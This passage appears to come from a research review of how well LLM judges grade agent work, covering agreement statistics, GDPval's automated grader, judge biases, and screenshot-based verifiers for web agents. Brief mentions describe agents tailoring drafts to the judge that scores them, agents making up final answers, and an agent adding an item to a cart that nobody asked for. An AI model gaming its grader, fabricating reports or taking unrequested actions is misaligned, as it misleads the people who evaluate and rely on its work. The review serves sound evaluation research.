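The 0–5 scale gave the best alignment overall, but its lead over 0–100 was small. The 0–10 scale did better than the 0–5 scale on MT-Bench (0.570 against 0.517), and the 0–100 scale did better on a test of sentence similarity. Averaging six models also helps. On the 0–5 scale, the ICCs of the individual models with the students ranged from 0.596 to 0.816. The ranking of scales may change for spreadsheets or designs, so researchers should validate a judge on the same scale that the benchmark will use.

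The benchmark-level results also show why a single measure is not enough. Humans and models differed by 8.5% of the 0–5 scale on MT-Bench and by 13% on ToxiGen, a set of texts for detecting toxic language. Yet agreement measured by ICC was lower on MT-Bench (0.517) than on ToxiGen (0.862). A likely reason is that the MT-Bench answers received similar scores, so even small differences between graders were large compared with the differences between answers.

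### Comparing the judge with a human grader

None of these measures shows whether a judge is good enough. A kappa of 0.62 may be poor if two experts reach 0.95 with each other, but impressive if they reach 0.50. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a statistical test of whether the judge matches a group of human graders about as well as one of the group's own members does.

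1. At least three people grade the same items, and the judge grades them too. Calderon and colleagues find that 50 to 100 items are usually enough.
2. The researchers set one person aside. For each item, they calculate how well the judge's grade matches those of the remaining people, and how well the excluded person's grade does. For pass or fail marks, this is the share of the remaining people who gave the same mark.
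3. They count how often the judge matches at least as well as the excluded person, and how often the person matches at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. A one-sided paired t-test checks whether the judge's share is higher than the person's share minus a margin, ε. The margin reflects the cost of human grading, and the recommended value is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for other skilled graders and 0.1 for crowd workers.
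5. The researchers repeat this for each person and correct for running several tests.
6. The *winning rate* is the share of people against whom the judge passes the t-test. If it is at least 0.5, the judge passes overall.

For example, if the judge matches the other experts better than one expert does on 12 of 100 items, worse on 18, and equally well on 70, the shares are 0.82 for the judge and 0.88 for the expert, because ties count for both. With a margin of 0.2, the judge beats this expert (p is about 0.006), although the expert was better more often. "Winning" therefore means that the judge is not much worse than the expert, and the margin sets how much worse is acceptable. In the experiments, nearly every model failed when the margin was below 0.05 and passed when it was above 0.3.

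Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed the test with some form of prompting. The test has two weaknesses that matter for agent benchmarks. First, researchers can make a judge look good by comparing it with careless graders, so they should also report how well the humans agree with each other. Second, skewed grades can make a poor judge look good. In a dataset of summaries, humans gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. Mistral-7B gave high scores about as often and did far better than the other models on the test's comparison measure, even though its scores across the whole dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with the humans' scores. This is a milder version of the problem with a judge that always marks "met". Calderon and colleagues offer a modified procedure for unbalanced labels.

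The original test also requires the same people to grade all the items, which is hard to arrange when one deliverable takes an expert an hour. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops this requirement. It repeatedly samples items and three human grades for each, then replaces one of the three with the judge's grade. The judge passes if this increases disagreement by no more than about 10%, with allowance for sampling error.

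Across 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, models passed the test in 71 of 201 pairings of judge and dataset with the default prompt, and in 95 when each judge used its best prompt. The second figure is somewhat inflated because it picks the best of several attempts. The researchers also checked the test itself on one dataset with known correct labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the humans passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2 on a chance-corrected scale, since a judge that answers at random can pass when the humans hardly agree.

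Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, take another approach. Three experts and 54 LLM judges scored 1,994 answers to questions as wrong, partly right or right. A judge first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average score, and 36 judges achieved this. The researchers then averaged each judge's kappa with the three experts and compared it with the experts' kappas with one another:

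z = (judge's average kappa − mean expert–expert kappa) / standard deviation of expert–expert kappas

Han and colleagues call a judge "human-like" if z lies between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if it is above 1. They found 23 human-like judges and four super-consistent ones. The second step catches judges that are consistently too strict or too generous. In their illustration, a judge that scores 0.3 points too low has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45, and fails badly.

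The z-score is imprecise because three experts form only three pairs, which give a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The standard deviation was also very small here, so a judge with a kappa of 0.753 counted as human-like while another with 0.749 did not. A different trio of experts could easily have shifted the cutoff. A high z-score is also hard to interpret, because a super-consistent judge may be filtering out the experts' mistakes or ignoring distinctions that some of them rightly make. Han and colleagues do not determine which explanation is correct.

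### Criteria, tasks and confidence intervals

All these calculations need a unit, and for rubric-graded work there are at least two candidates: the criterion and the whole task. High accuracy on criteria can go with poor accuracy on tasks. If a judge is right on 97% of criteria, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all 20 criteria of a task right is

0.97^20 = 0.54

so only 54% of tasks receive a fully correct grade. With the 71 criteria that tasks in the Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark have on average, the figure would be about 12%.

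Errors are rarely independent. Over 100 tasks with 20 criteria each, a judge that is 97% accurate on criteria makes 60 errors. If each error falls in a different task, only 40% of tasks have a fully correct grade. If the judge instead fails to open the files of three tasks and gets every criterion in them wrong, 97% of tasks have a fully correct grade. Accuracy on criteria is the same in both cases, so researchers need to measure accuracy on tasks separately.

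The effect of a wrong verdict depends on the scoring rule. *MyPCBench* (2026), a benchmark of computer use, reports both a weighted share of criteria met and a "perfect rate", the share of tasks in which the agent meets every criterion. With 20 equally weighted criteria, one wrong verdict changes a task's weighted share by five percentage points, but it can turn a perfect task into a failed one. The judge in the worked table has a false fail rate of 3.6%. If its errors were independent and a deliverable had to meet all 20 criteria to pass, the judge would fail 52% of flawless deliverables and pass 20% of deliverables with exactly one unmet criterion.

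*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) reports agreement on both individual criteria and whole runs for agents that work across several desktop applications. The judge and human graders agreed on 90.5% of 4,390 criteria. Each passed 29 of the 245 runs, but only 22 of those runs were the same. The judge therefore failed seven of the 29 runs that humans passed, or 24%, and passed seven others that humans failed. Raw agreement on whole runs was 94%, higher than on criteria, because most runs failed and one unmet criterion was enough to fail them. A leaderboard based on the judge would have shown the right pass rate, but about a quarter of the runs that a researcher studied as successes would have been ones that humans failed.

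The choice of unit also affects confidence intervals. If the 200 verdicts in the worked table were independent, the 95% interval for the raw agreement of 85.5% would run from about 81% to 90%. But the verdicts come from only ten tasks, and errors can cluster within a task. Suppose the judge misread one workbook and made 14 of its 29 errors there, with one or two errors in each of the other tasks. Another sample of ten tasks might contain no such workbook, or three, so the interval should be wider.

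A *bootstrap* estimates this uncertainty by drawing many new samples from the data, with replacement, and recalculating the result for each. It should draw whole tasks, keeping each task's 20 criteria together, which gives an interval of about 73% to 93%. Drawing single criteria would treat the 14 errors as unrelated and make the interval far too narrow. Even the wider interval is approximate with only ten tasks, because correlated criteria add less information than independent ones would. Several runs of the same task should also stay together, because a confusing instruction or a wrong expected value affects all of them.

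Some studies of LLM judges already resample groups of related judgments instead of single judgments. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) resamples whole prompts, because the judge scored four similar answers to each. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research proposals, resampling 200 groups of related comparisons instead of the 1,200 single comparisons widened the confidence intervals by 11% to 27% and left the ranking of models unchanged. The intervals could widen much more for rubrics with dozens of criteria about the same file.

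The t-test in the Alternative Annotator Test, which compares a judge with human graders, treats items as independent, so 100 criteria from five workbooks are not equivalent to the 100 items that Calderon and colleagues have in mind. Using one overall grade per task avoids the problem but requires experts to grade many more tasks.

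## LLM judges that compare or score whole pieces of work

An LLM judge can give a single verdict on a whole deliverable instead of checking criteria one by one. In *pairwise judging*, the judge receives the task, any input files and two deliverables, and decides which deliverable is better or declares a tie. In *overall scoring*, it receives one deliverable and returns a score, such as 7 out of 10. Both methods let the judge weigh strengths and faults that no rubric anticipated, but the verdict alone doesn't show why the judge reached it.

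### From verdicts to win rates

Researchers turn pairwise verdicts into a *win rate*. Suppose a judge compares an agent's sales memos with memos by human analysts 100 times, and the agent wins 40 comparisons, ties 16 and loses 44. Its win rate is 40% if only wins count, 48% if a tie counts as half a win, and 56% if a tie counts as a full win. A published win rate is hard to interpret without knowing how ties were counted.

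The result of a comparison also depends on what the work is compared with, since a poor memo can still beat a worse one. OpenAI's GDPval gives all models the same baseline by comparing their work with a human professional's. Without a common baseline, researchers can hold a tournament. In *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), an LLM judge compared AI-written research reports over six rounds of a Swiss-style tournament, which pairs reports with similar results so far.

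With overall scoring, the judge doesn't need a second deliverable for comparison, and the score can show whether the work is fit for use if each point on the scale is defined. But the judge has to apply the scale consistently to every deliverable, whereas in a comparison it only has to decide which of two is better.

The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and holds them to the fixed standard it expects of human work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported an average of 65% for the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, later tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, and found that none met the standard for employees. Ranking the six against each other would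 not have shown this.

### Position, length and self-preference bias

A judge with *position bias* favours whichever deliverable it sees first, or whichever it sees second. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), which tests 14 models on 502 two-choice questions about research and engineering, notes that many models change their answers when only the order of the candidates changes. It therefore asks every question in both orders and counts it as correct only if both answers are right. Under this rule, a judge that guesses at random scores 25% on average and one that always picks the first candidate scores 0%, although both would average 50% if each answer were scored separately.

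Randomising the order takes only one verdict per pair. It stops position bias from systematically helping one agent, though the bias still produces some wrong verdicts. Without randomisation, a judge can also score well on a test just by favouring one side. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, report a position skew of 0.916 in their pairs of good and bad items, which fell to about 0.5 when they randomised the sides. If the skew is the share of pairs with the better item on one particular side, a judge that always chose that side would have seemed 92% accurate. They also scrubbed the file names, which can reveal the answer.

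*Length bias* is a preference for longer work even when the extra text adds nothing. *Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026) lists it with position bias and self-preference among the failures that early research on chatbot judges exposed. It is hard to remove because length and quality are related. For example, a memo that explains three causes of a fall in sales will probably be longer and better than a memo that explains one. Setting a page limit in the task helps, and telling the judge to ignore length can help too. To test whether that instruction works, researchers can pad a memo with empty sentences and check whether the verdict changes. They can also estimate statistically what the win rate would be if both deliverables were equally long.

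*Self-preference* means that a judge favours work by its own model or a closely related one. The usual remedy is to use a judge from another company, or several judges from different companies.

When a model ranks its own work highly, that ranking may be correct. To show bias, researchers need cases in which experts found the other work better and the model still chose its own. Even then, the model may favour AI-written work in general, and using a judge from another company would not remove that bias.

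### GDPval's experts and its automated grader

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of a pairwise judge with practitioners on finished work. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, all based on real work by experienced professionals. The researchers published 220 of these tasks and used them to compare models with the professionals. Experts from the relevant occupation saw the request and input files, ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables and explained their choices. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, giving nine comparisons per model for each task.

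The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with the professionals. To blind the grading, Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files, but they did not change the style, so experts may have recognised some models. For example, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

When other experts re-examined GPT-5 deliverables that had lost, their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23% the second expert thought the model's deliverable was better. So a win rate doesn't measure how often the work is acceptable, and a single expert's preference is a fairly noisy measurement.

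The automated grader, built on GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, makes the same kind of comparison. Patwardhan and colleagues code each verdict as 1 if the grader prefers the model's deliverable, 0 if it prefers the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. For an expert's verdict H and the automated grader's verdict A,

agreement = 1 − |H − A|

Identical verdicts score 1, opposite verdicts score 0, and a tie paired with a win or a loss scores 0.5. The grader's agreement with experts averaged 65.7% over three runs, compared with 70.8% between two experts. The confidence intervals come from resampling the grades of each deliverable, so they reflect noise in the grading but not how much the result would vary with different tasks.

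These figures leave out 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader often could not grade or was less likely to grade reliably. Some tasks need internet access, which it lacks, and three software tasks need programming languages other than Python. Missing fonts make some documents look different to the grader than to a person, and it struggles with sounds other than speech. The figures also leave out attempts on which the grader crashed or returned no valid score, so the 66% measures its agreement only on work it can handle.

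Agreement was highest for weak models, but their work is the easiest to tell from a professional's, so grading it correctly takes little skill. GPT-4o had a win rate of 12.5%, so, ignoring ties, a grader that always chose the professional would agree with the experts 87.5% of the time. Kappa or a similar measure would correct for agreement of this kind. Patwardhan and colleagues consider such measures less applicable because the verdicts are ordered, but there are versions for ordered verdicts.

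The grader agreed less with experts on capable OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to self-preference. The drop alone is weak evidence because experts also agree less with one another about strong models. The grader came closest to the experts' own level of agreement on models from other companies, which fits self-preference, but a grader that was too harsh on OpenAI's models would produce the same pattern. Reporting the average signed difference between the grader's verdicts and the experts' for each model would show whether the grader was too lenient or too harsh.

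### Is the grader five points short of the maximum?

Patwardhan and colleagues describe the grader's 66% agreement with experts as only 5% below the experts' 71% agreement with each other. The maximum may be higher than 71%, though, which would leave the grader further from it. When two experts disagree, at least one of them may have made a mistake, and a judge that made no mistakes would agree with each expert more often than the experts agree with each other.

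A simple model shows how much more often. Suppose every comparison has two possible outcomes and a consensus answer, and each expert gives that answer with probability p, independently of the others. Two experts agree if both match the consensus or both miss it, so their agreement a is

a = p² + (1 − p)²

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

With a = 0.71, p is about 0.82. A perfect judge always gives the consensus answer and would therefore agree with a single expert 82% of the time, which puts the grader 16 points short instead of five. If the grader matches the consensus with probability j, and its errors are independent of the experts' errors, then

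0.66 = j × p + (1 − j) × (1 − p)

and j is about 0.75. The grader departs from the consensus in 25% of comparisons, against 18% for an individual expert.

The 82% maximum depends on the model's assumption that all comparisons are equally hard. Suppose instead that experts are unanimous on 42% of comparisons and evenly split on the other 58%. Two experts would still agree 71% of the time (42% plus half of 58%), but no judge could agree with an expert more often than that, and the grader would be five points below the maximum. Real comparisons probably fall between these extremes, which puts the maximum between 71% and 82%.

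GDPval's three expert verdicts per attempt cannot narrow this range, because both versions of the model predict that all three experts will agree on 56.5% of attempts. With five experts, the first version predicts that all five will agree on 38% of attempts and the second predicts 46%, so a larger panel on even part of the tasks would help narrow the range.

It is also doubtful that the grader's errors are independent of the experts' errors. If an attractive layout distracts both the experts and the grader from a wrong figure, they will agree because they made the same mistake, and the grader's true accuracy will be lower than 75%.

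Ties complicate the calculation further. The two-outcome model could treat a tie as a coin toss. A tie against a win would then earn half a point on average, as in GDPval's formula, but two ties would also earn half a point on average, whereas they count as a full point in the formula. The published agreement is therefore slightly too high to use in the model. For example, if two experts both called a tie in the same 6% of comparisons, their 71% agreement would become 68%, and a perfect judge would agree with each of them 80% of the time.

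The grader is still useful because it is much faster and cheaper than experts. But Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute and recommend expert comparison.

### A judge that agrees with experts more than they agree with each other

The same model explains how an LLM judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. In the study by Artiles and colleagues, the judge agreed with individual experts on 68% of judgments, while two experts agreed on only 58%. The experts were 50 people recruited online and screened for a graduate degree and for expertise in computer science or AI. Each compared one pair of research reports without knowing which method had produced which report, and five people judged each of the ten pairs.

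If two experts agree with each other 58% of the time, that implies each matches the consensus 70% of the time. A perfect judge would then agree with an expert 70% of the time, and a judge that agrees with an expert 68% of the time would match the consensus in 95% of comparisons. Artiles and colleagues also conclude that the judge is closer to the consensus than a typical expert is.

Ten pairs are too few to be confident of that. The 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from 54% to 80%. At 54%, the judge would match the consensus only 60% of the time, and 80% is higher than even a perfect judge could reach in this model. The judge also matched the expert majority on eight of the ten pairs, but that adds little evidence. If each expert is right 70% of the time, the majority of five is right 84% of the time, so a perfect judge would also be expected to match it on about eight.

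The low agreement between experts may also be partly due to how the panel was chosen. The experts were screened for degrees and general expertise, and specialists in each report's exact subject might have agreed more often and noticed more of the judge's errors. The judge then made the 224 comparisons behind the study's ranking of reports, so confidence in that ranking depends heavily on these ten pairs. Artiles and colleagues did at least use both presentation orders for the ranking.

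### Judging research proposals

LLM judges did much worse on plans that nobody had yet carried out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers independently scored each group of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

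Baig and colleagues struggled to find proposals on which people agreed. Estimated agreement between researchers was 53% before discussion and 68% for preferences they held with strong confidence afterward. They kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale and limited how often each proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%. Because these pairs were unusually clear cases, the same researchers would agree much less often on an ordinary pair.

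Even on these clear cases, the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite only 60% of the time. The confidence intervals extend about ten percentage points either way, so this result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general agent benchmarks.

The gap between models and humans may be larger than 17 points. The 77% figure for human agreement combines scores that may have come from different researchers for the two proposals, so one lenient researcher can distort the comparison. Agreement was 83% where another researcher had scored both proposals, but only 50 of the 92 pairs have such data. The 83% is arguably the fairer comparison because the models saw both proposals together.

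Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, getting 69% right. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to put too much weight on how directly each one answered it. If the 74 pairs are part of the 92, Fable 5 got only about four of the other 18 right. Guessing would get about nine right, so Fable 5 may have been applying a different standard from the researchers.

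Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, partly because of the 69% figure. They also call for larger and more varied tests, since 92 pairs are too few to rank the models with any confidence.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. If the commenter is right, the labels partly reflect first impressions, and a judge that found a real flaw after an hour's reading could be marked wrong. The labels also reflect the researchers' expectations for the projects, which could be wrong even where the researchers agreed.

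### Scoring patent drafts

Koike-Akino and colleagues tested overall scoring on patent applications. AI systems and a skilled human drafter turned ten scientific reports into more than a hundred drafts. An LLM judge scored each draft from 1 to 10 on five aspects of quality. It scored each draft five times, and the researchers averaged the repeated scores. One patent attorney, who had not written any of the drafts, independently scored 22 of them.

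| Aspect | Correlation | Average absolute difference | Judge minus attorney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecution resilience (how well the draft would survive examination) | 0.04 | 1.58 | +1.58 |
| Claim strength | 0.10 | 0.32 | +0.06 |
| Disclosure strength | 0.62 | 3.41 | +3.41 |
| Figure quality | 0.83 | 2.61 | +2.61 |
| Filing readiness | 0.21 | 1.57 | +1.57 |
| Overall | 0.72 | 1.85 | +1.85 |

The overall correlation was 0.72, but agreement varied widely between criteria. The judge ranked drafts much as the attorney did on figures, but their rankings barely agreed on resilience or readiness for filing. The low correlation for claim strength is less concerning because the two sets of scores differed by only 0.32 points on average. This suggests that both graders gave nearly every draft a similar score, which would leave too little variation for a meaningful correlation.

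The judge was also consistently more generous than the attorney. On every aspect except claim strength, the average absolute difference between their scores equals the average signed difference, which can happen only if the judge scored practically every draft at least as high as the attorney did. The judge also scored most AI systems above the human drafter, especially on disclosure and figures, where it was most generous. A constant excess would not change that ranking, but the ranking could be wrong if the judge was more generous to AI drafts than to human ones. Because only one attorney graded, some of the excess may reflect a strict attorney.

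Koike-Akino and colleagues then let the agents revise their drafts using the judge's feedback. A fast, low-reasoning agent improved from 5.43 to 6.71 over four rounds, compared with 6.33 when it revised without feedback. But the same judge wrote the feedback and scored the drafts, so the agent may have partly tailored its drafts to that judge's scoring. The researchers warn that higher scores from the judge don't establish that a professional would find the drafts better. Having several attorneys compare the first and last drafts blind would test this directly.

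## LLM judges that check criteria against files, logs and screenshots

In benchmarks with rubrics, an LLM judge usually grades each criterion separately. Grading a narrow criterion is less subjective than comparing whole deliverables, so accuracy depends largely on whether the judge has the relevant evidence. For example, a judge can easily check that "the total is a formula" if it has the workbook, but it cannot verify this from the agent's closing message alone.

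| What the judge sees | What it can settle in the sales task | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Final message | What the agent says it did | Whether the workbook exists |
| Trajectory | Which files the agent opened; the code that wrote the total | How the chart turned out |
| Text extracted from the files | Values, labels and the wording of the memo | Layout, and often formulas |
| Screenshots | Whether the chart is readable | Formulas, and anything that never appeared on screen |
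| The files themselves, through tools | Formulas, a recomputed total, the chart's source cells | How the agent got there, unless the judge also has the trajectory |

### Single calls, fixed workflows and judges that choose their own checks

The simplest judge is a single call to a model. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), the judges grading code repairs received the repository's name, the bug report and the agent's patch, and returned a verdict with a probability. They couldn't run the patch. The judges grading customer-service tasks received the policy and the whole conversation, including tool calls and their results.

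Other judges take several steps. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes their work as a loop:

a_t ~ π(· | s_t), o_t = Ω(a_t)

s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t), ŷ = g(s_T)

Here s_t is the information the judge has at step t, starting with the agent's work. The judge's policy π selects a check a_t, such as opening a sheet. The check returns a result o_t, which updates that information, and the judge reaches its verdict ŷ after the last step T. At least one step must obtain evidence, verify something specific or reconsider a judgment in light of another check, so asking a model for the same score five times doesn't qualify.

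In a *fixed workflow*, the designer sets the steps in advance, for example extracting the text, picking the relevant pages and then grading. An *adaptive judge* chooses each step after seeing the results of the earlier ones. If it finds an empty cell where a spreadsheet's total should be, it can search the other sheets, whereas a fixed workflow searches them only if its designer expected the problem.

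### Reading reports and trajectories

When an agent's task is to write a research report, the report is often its final message, so a judge that reads that message has most of the evidence it needs. RuVerBench, the test set in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, has 1,615 criteria for such reports and 843 for coding agents. For the coding criteria, the judge reads the agent's whole trajectory. Hired annotators and an internal group independently labelled every criterion. The two groups agreed on 90.4% of the criteria (kappa 0.81), and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

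Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest balanced accuracy on reports, 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 had the highest on coding, 89.4%. The human reference scores against the final labels were 94.5% on reports and 90.5% on coding, so the best judges did about as well as people. However, the researchers had removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or unverifiable, and a working benchmark may still contain such criteria.

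Nearly all the judges did worse on coding, where the average trajectory is 49,000 tokens long, about seven times the length of a report, and the evidence for one criterion may be spread across distant tool calls. Asking for four or five verdicts in one call made little difference on reports, but on coding it lowered every tested model's accuracy, often by ten points or more. Taking a majority vote over three to five repeated verdicts recovered some accuracy. More votes added little, since they can't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

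Judges with similar accuracy made different mistakes. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the average overlap between two models' errors was only 16% on reports and 21% on coding. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict on coding and the other two too lenient, so an agent's score would depend on the judge. A prompt that helped one judge could also hurt another. Telling the judge to require that criteria be explicitly and completely satisfied raised the coding accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points and lowered that of Kimi K2.6 by 9.2.

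### Judging without a reference answer

Many rubric criteria state the expected value, so the judge doesn't have to work it out. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested each of six LLM judges with and without the correct answer. Models planned sequences of tool calls for business software, and the judges graded the choice of tools, their arguments, their order and their coverage of the request. The judges' grades were compared with those of a program that checks each plan against the correct sequence. On 120 plans, the program agreed with one human annotator on 92.7% of grades.

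On hard requests without a reference, all six judges had about 77–82% agreement with the program, regardless of their size. Verma and colleagues call this a structural ceiling and attribute it mainly to the difficulty of the task. Their measure of agreement suggests a less favorable explanation, because it is 1 minus the difference between the two grades on a scale from 0 to 1, as in GDPval.

A judge that gives every plan full marks would have an average agreement equal to the plans' average quality, and the prompt without a reference set full marks as the default. Agreement varied much more with the model that wrote the plans than with the judge. It was 69–73% for plans by the weakest model and 83–85% for plans by Llama 3.3 70B. The judges may therefore have found few of the errors, even with 80% agreement.

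A different prompt, which made half marks the default, raised agreement by four to six points for the two weakest models' plans. It changed agreement by one point or less for the other three, so the prompt alone doesn't explain the band.

Showing the correct sequence helped some judges but lowered agreement by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Verma and colleagues found that these two models penalised plans that were equivalent to the reference but ordered the steps differently. Gemini did no worse with a reference from an unrelated task than with the correct one, so having any reference may have made it stricter. A reference workbook could cause the same problem in the sales task if the judge failed a correct total because it was in a different cell.

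### Screenshots of web tasks

Many web tasks leave no file behind, and the judge has to rely on records of what appeared in the browser. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, had six experts label 1,302 runs by web agents. On the subset that a second expert also labelled, the two agreed about success 89.3% of the time. None of the 12 LLM judges reached a precision of 70%, which means that at least three in ten of the runs each judge passed were failures. (The benchmarks' own hard-coded checks were more precise but missed many more successes.)

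These judges are now old, and most of them saw only the agent's actions and the final page. Including the page helped surprisingly little. GPT-4o mini had a precision of 60.7% without the page, 61.5% with a text outline of it and 64.5% with a screenshot. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) extends this kind of test to phone agents, and its annotators could replay each run as a video.

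The last page a web agent visits may not show whether it completed the task. If the user asked for the cheapest hotel, the prices needed to check the answer probably appeared several pages earlier. The judge from the WebVoyager benchmark therefore reads up to 30 screenshots and the agent's final answer, but not the list of actions. WebJudge extracts the key points of the task, rates each screenshot for relevance, and reads only the most relevant ones, along with the full list of actions. It leaves out the final answer because the agent may have made it up.

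Microsoft's Universal Verifier selects screenshots separately for each criterion. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe a workflow that runs roughly as follows:

1. A model writes a rubric from the task alone. Earlier versions wrote and scored the rubric in one call, and the criteria tended to fit whatever the agent had done.
2. The judge makes a first pass over the criteria using only the agent's actions and messages.
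3. A model rates every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion and keeps the best few for each.
4. The judge extracts evidence from those screenshots. It drops criteria whose conditions didn't arise, such as the price of a seat on a flight that doesn't exist.
5. It scores the rubric again with this evidence, which overrides the agent's claims.
6. It looks for side effects that nobody requested. In one run, the user wanted a comparison of shipping costs and the agent also put the product in the cart.
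7. It decides whether the agent achieved the user's goal, and lists the failures.

A typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 model calls.

The verifier reports two grades. The *process grade* is the share of points that the agent earned on the criteria that applied:

process grade = points earned / points available

The *outcome grade* is a yes or no on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but is blocked by a login wall can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome. Separate process and outcome grades help distinguish poor work by the agent from obstacles outside its control.

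Rosset and colleagues estimate that better rubrics alone produced about half of the improvement in kappa during development. In one task, the agent had to find a concert and then songs by the performers. An early rubric also required ticket prices and web links, which the user had not requested, and the run failed with five points out of nine. Under the improved rubric, the same run earned five out of six and passed.

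To test the verifier, the researchers built CUAVerifierBench from runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. In-house experts labelled 140 runs. External annotators managed by the company Browserbase labelled another 106, with two people per run. The table gives error rates for the outcome grade.

| Judge | Model | In-house: false pass | In-house: false fail | Browserbase: false pass | Browserbase: false fail |
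|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

The Universal Verifier had by far the fewest false passes. A newer model explains part of the improvement, since switching WebVoyager to GPT-5.2 also cut its false pass rate on the in-house runs from 45% to 10%. But the switch nearly doubled WebVoyager's false fail rate, whereas the Universal Verifier had a moderate number of false fails.

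Still, failing almost a third of the successful runs is a lot for a benchmark. On the WebVoyager tasks, Fara-7B's success rate was 74.6% according to the benchmark's own judge and 37.9% according to the Universal Verifier. Given both judges' error rates, the true rate is probably in between.

### Which human labels the Universal Verifier matched

Two features of the study may make the Universal Verifier look better than it is. The in-house runs were its development set, and the lead researcher ran 32 experiments over three weeks, measuring progress by agreement with the human labels. With identical prompts, kappa on these runs could range from 0.64 to 0.71, so choosing versions by kappa partly selects for luck. The in-house annotators also followed the guidelines that the researchers based the verifier on. The 1% false pass rate is therefore weak evidence of how the verifier would do on new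 tasks with other annotators.

The Browserbase runs are a better test, but their annotators graded in two stages. In the *blind* stage, they saw the task, the trajectory and the verifier's rubric without scores. In the *informed* stage, they read the verifier's verdict and scores and said whether they agreed. Readers can work out from the appendices which labels were used to calculate each kappa for the outcome grade.

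| Comparison | Human labels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier and in-house experts | Development set | 0.64 |
| Verifier and Browserbase annotators | Blind | 0.39 |
| Verifier and Browserbase annotators | Informed | 0.63 |
| Verifier and Browserbase annotators, average of three new runs of the verifier | Informed | 0.58 |
| Two Browserbase annotators | Blind | 0.57 |
| Two Browserbase annotators | Informed | 0.53 |

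When people label without seeing the verifier's opinion, the verifier agrees with them much less than they agree with each other (a kappa of 0.39 against 0.57). Rosset and colleagues conclude that the two levels of agreement are about the same, but their figure for the verifier, 0.58, was calculated from labels that people gave after reading its opinion. They compare it with a range of 0.53–0.57 between humans. Their conclusion holds up better for the process grade, where the verifier's blind kappa with humans was 0.43 and the kappa between two annotators was 0.36 to 0.45, depending on how they recorded their grades.

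The annotators changed 34 outcome grades in the informed stage, about one in six. Of these changes, 33 were towards the verifier's grade, and 31 of those were from success to failure. The published error rates imply that the annotators passed about 30 of the 106 runs in the blind stage and about 17 in the informed stage, while the verifier passed about 15. The verifier's false fail rate was 62% against the blind labels and 35% against the informed ones.

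The informed labels aren't necessarily worse, since some of the changes may correct mistakes. In one run, the agent looked for the cheapest used Porsche that met certain conditions. The annotator passed the run because the agent had set all the right filters, then corrected the grade after the verifier pointed out a cheaper listing in the results. In other cases the annotator may have deferred to a detailed argument, and researchers can't tell from the final grades which changes were corrections and which were deference. They could show some annotators an equally detailed argument for the opposite verdict. If those annotators also changed their grades, persuasion would explain part of the shift.

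The informed labels also distort the comparison with other judges. The error rates for WebVoyager and WebJudge on the Browserbase runs are measured against the same labels, but the annotators never read those judges' reasoning. Measuring all three judges against the blind labels would be fairer.

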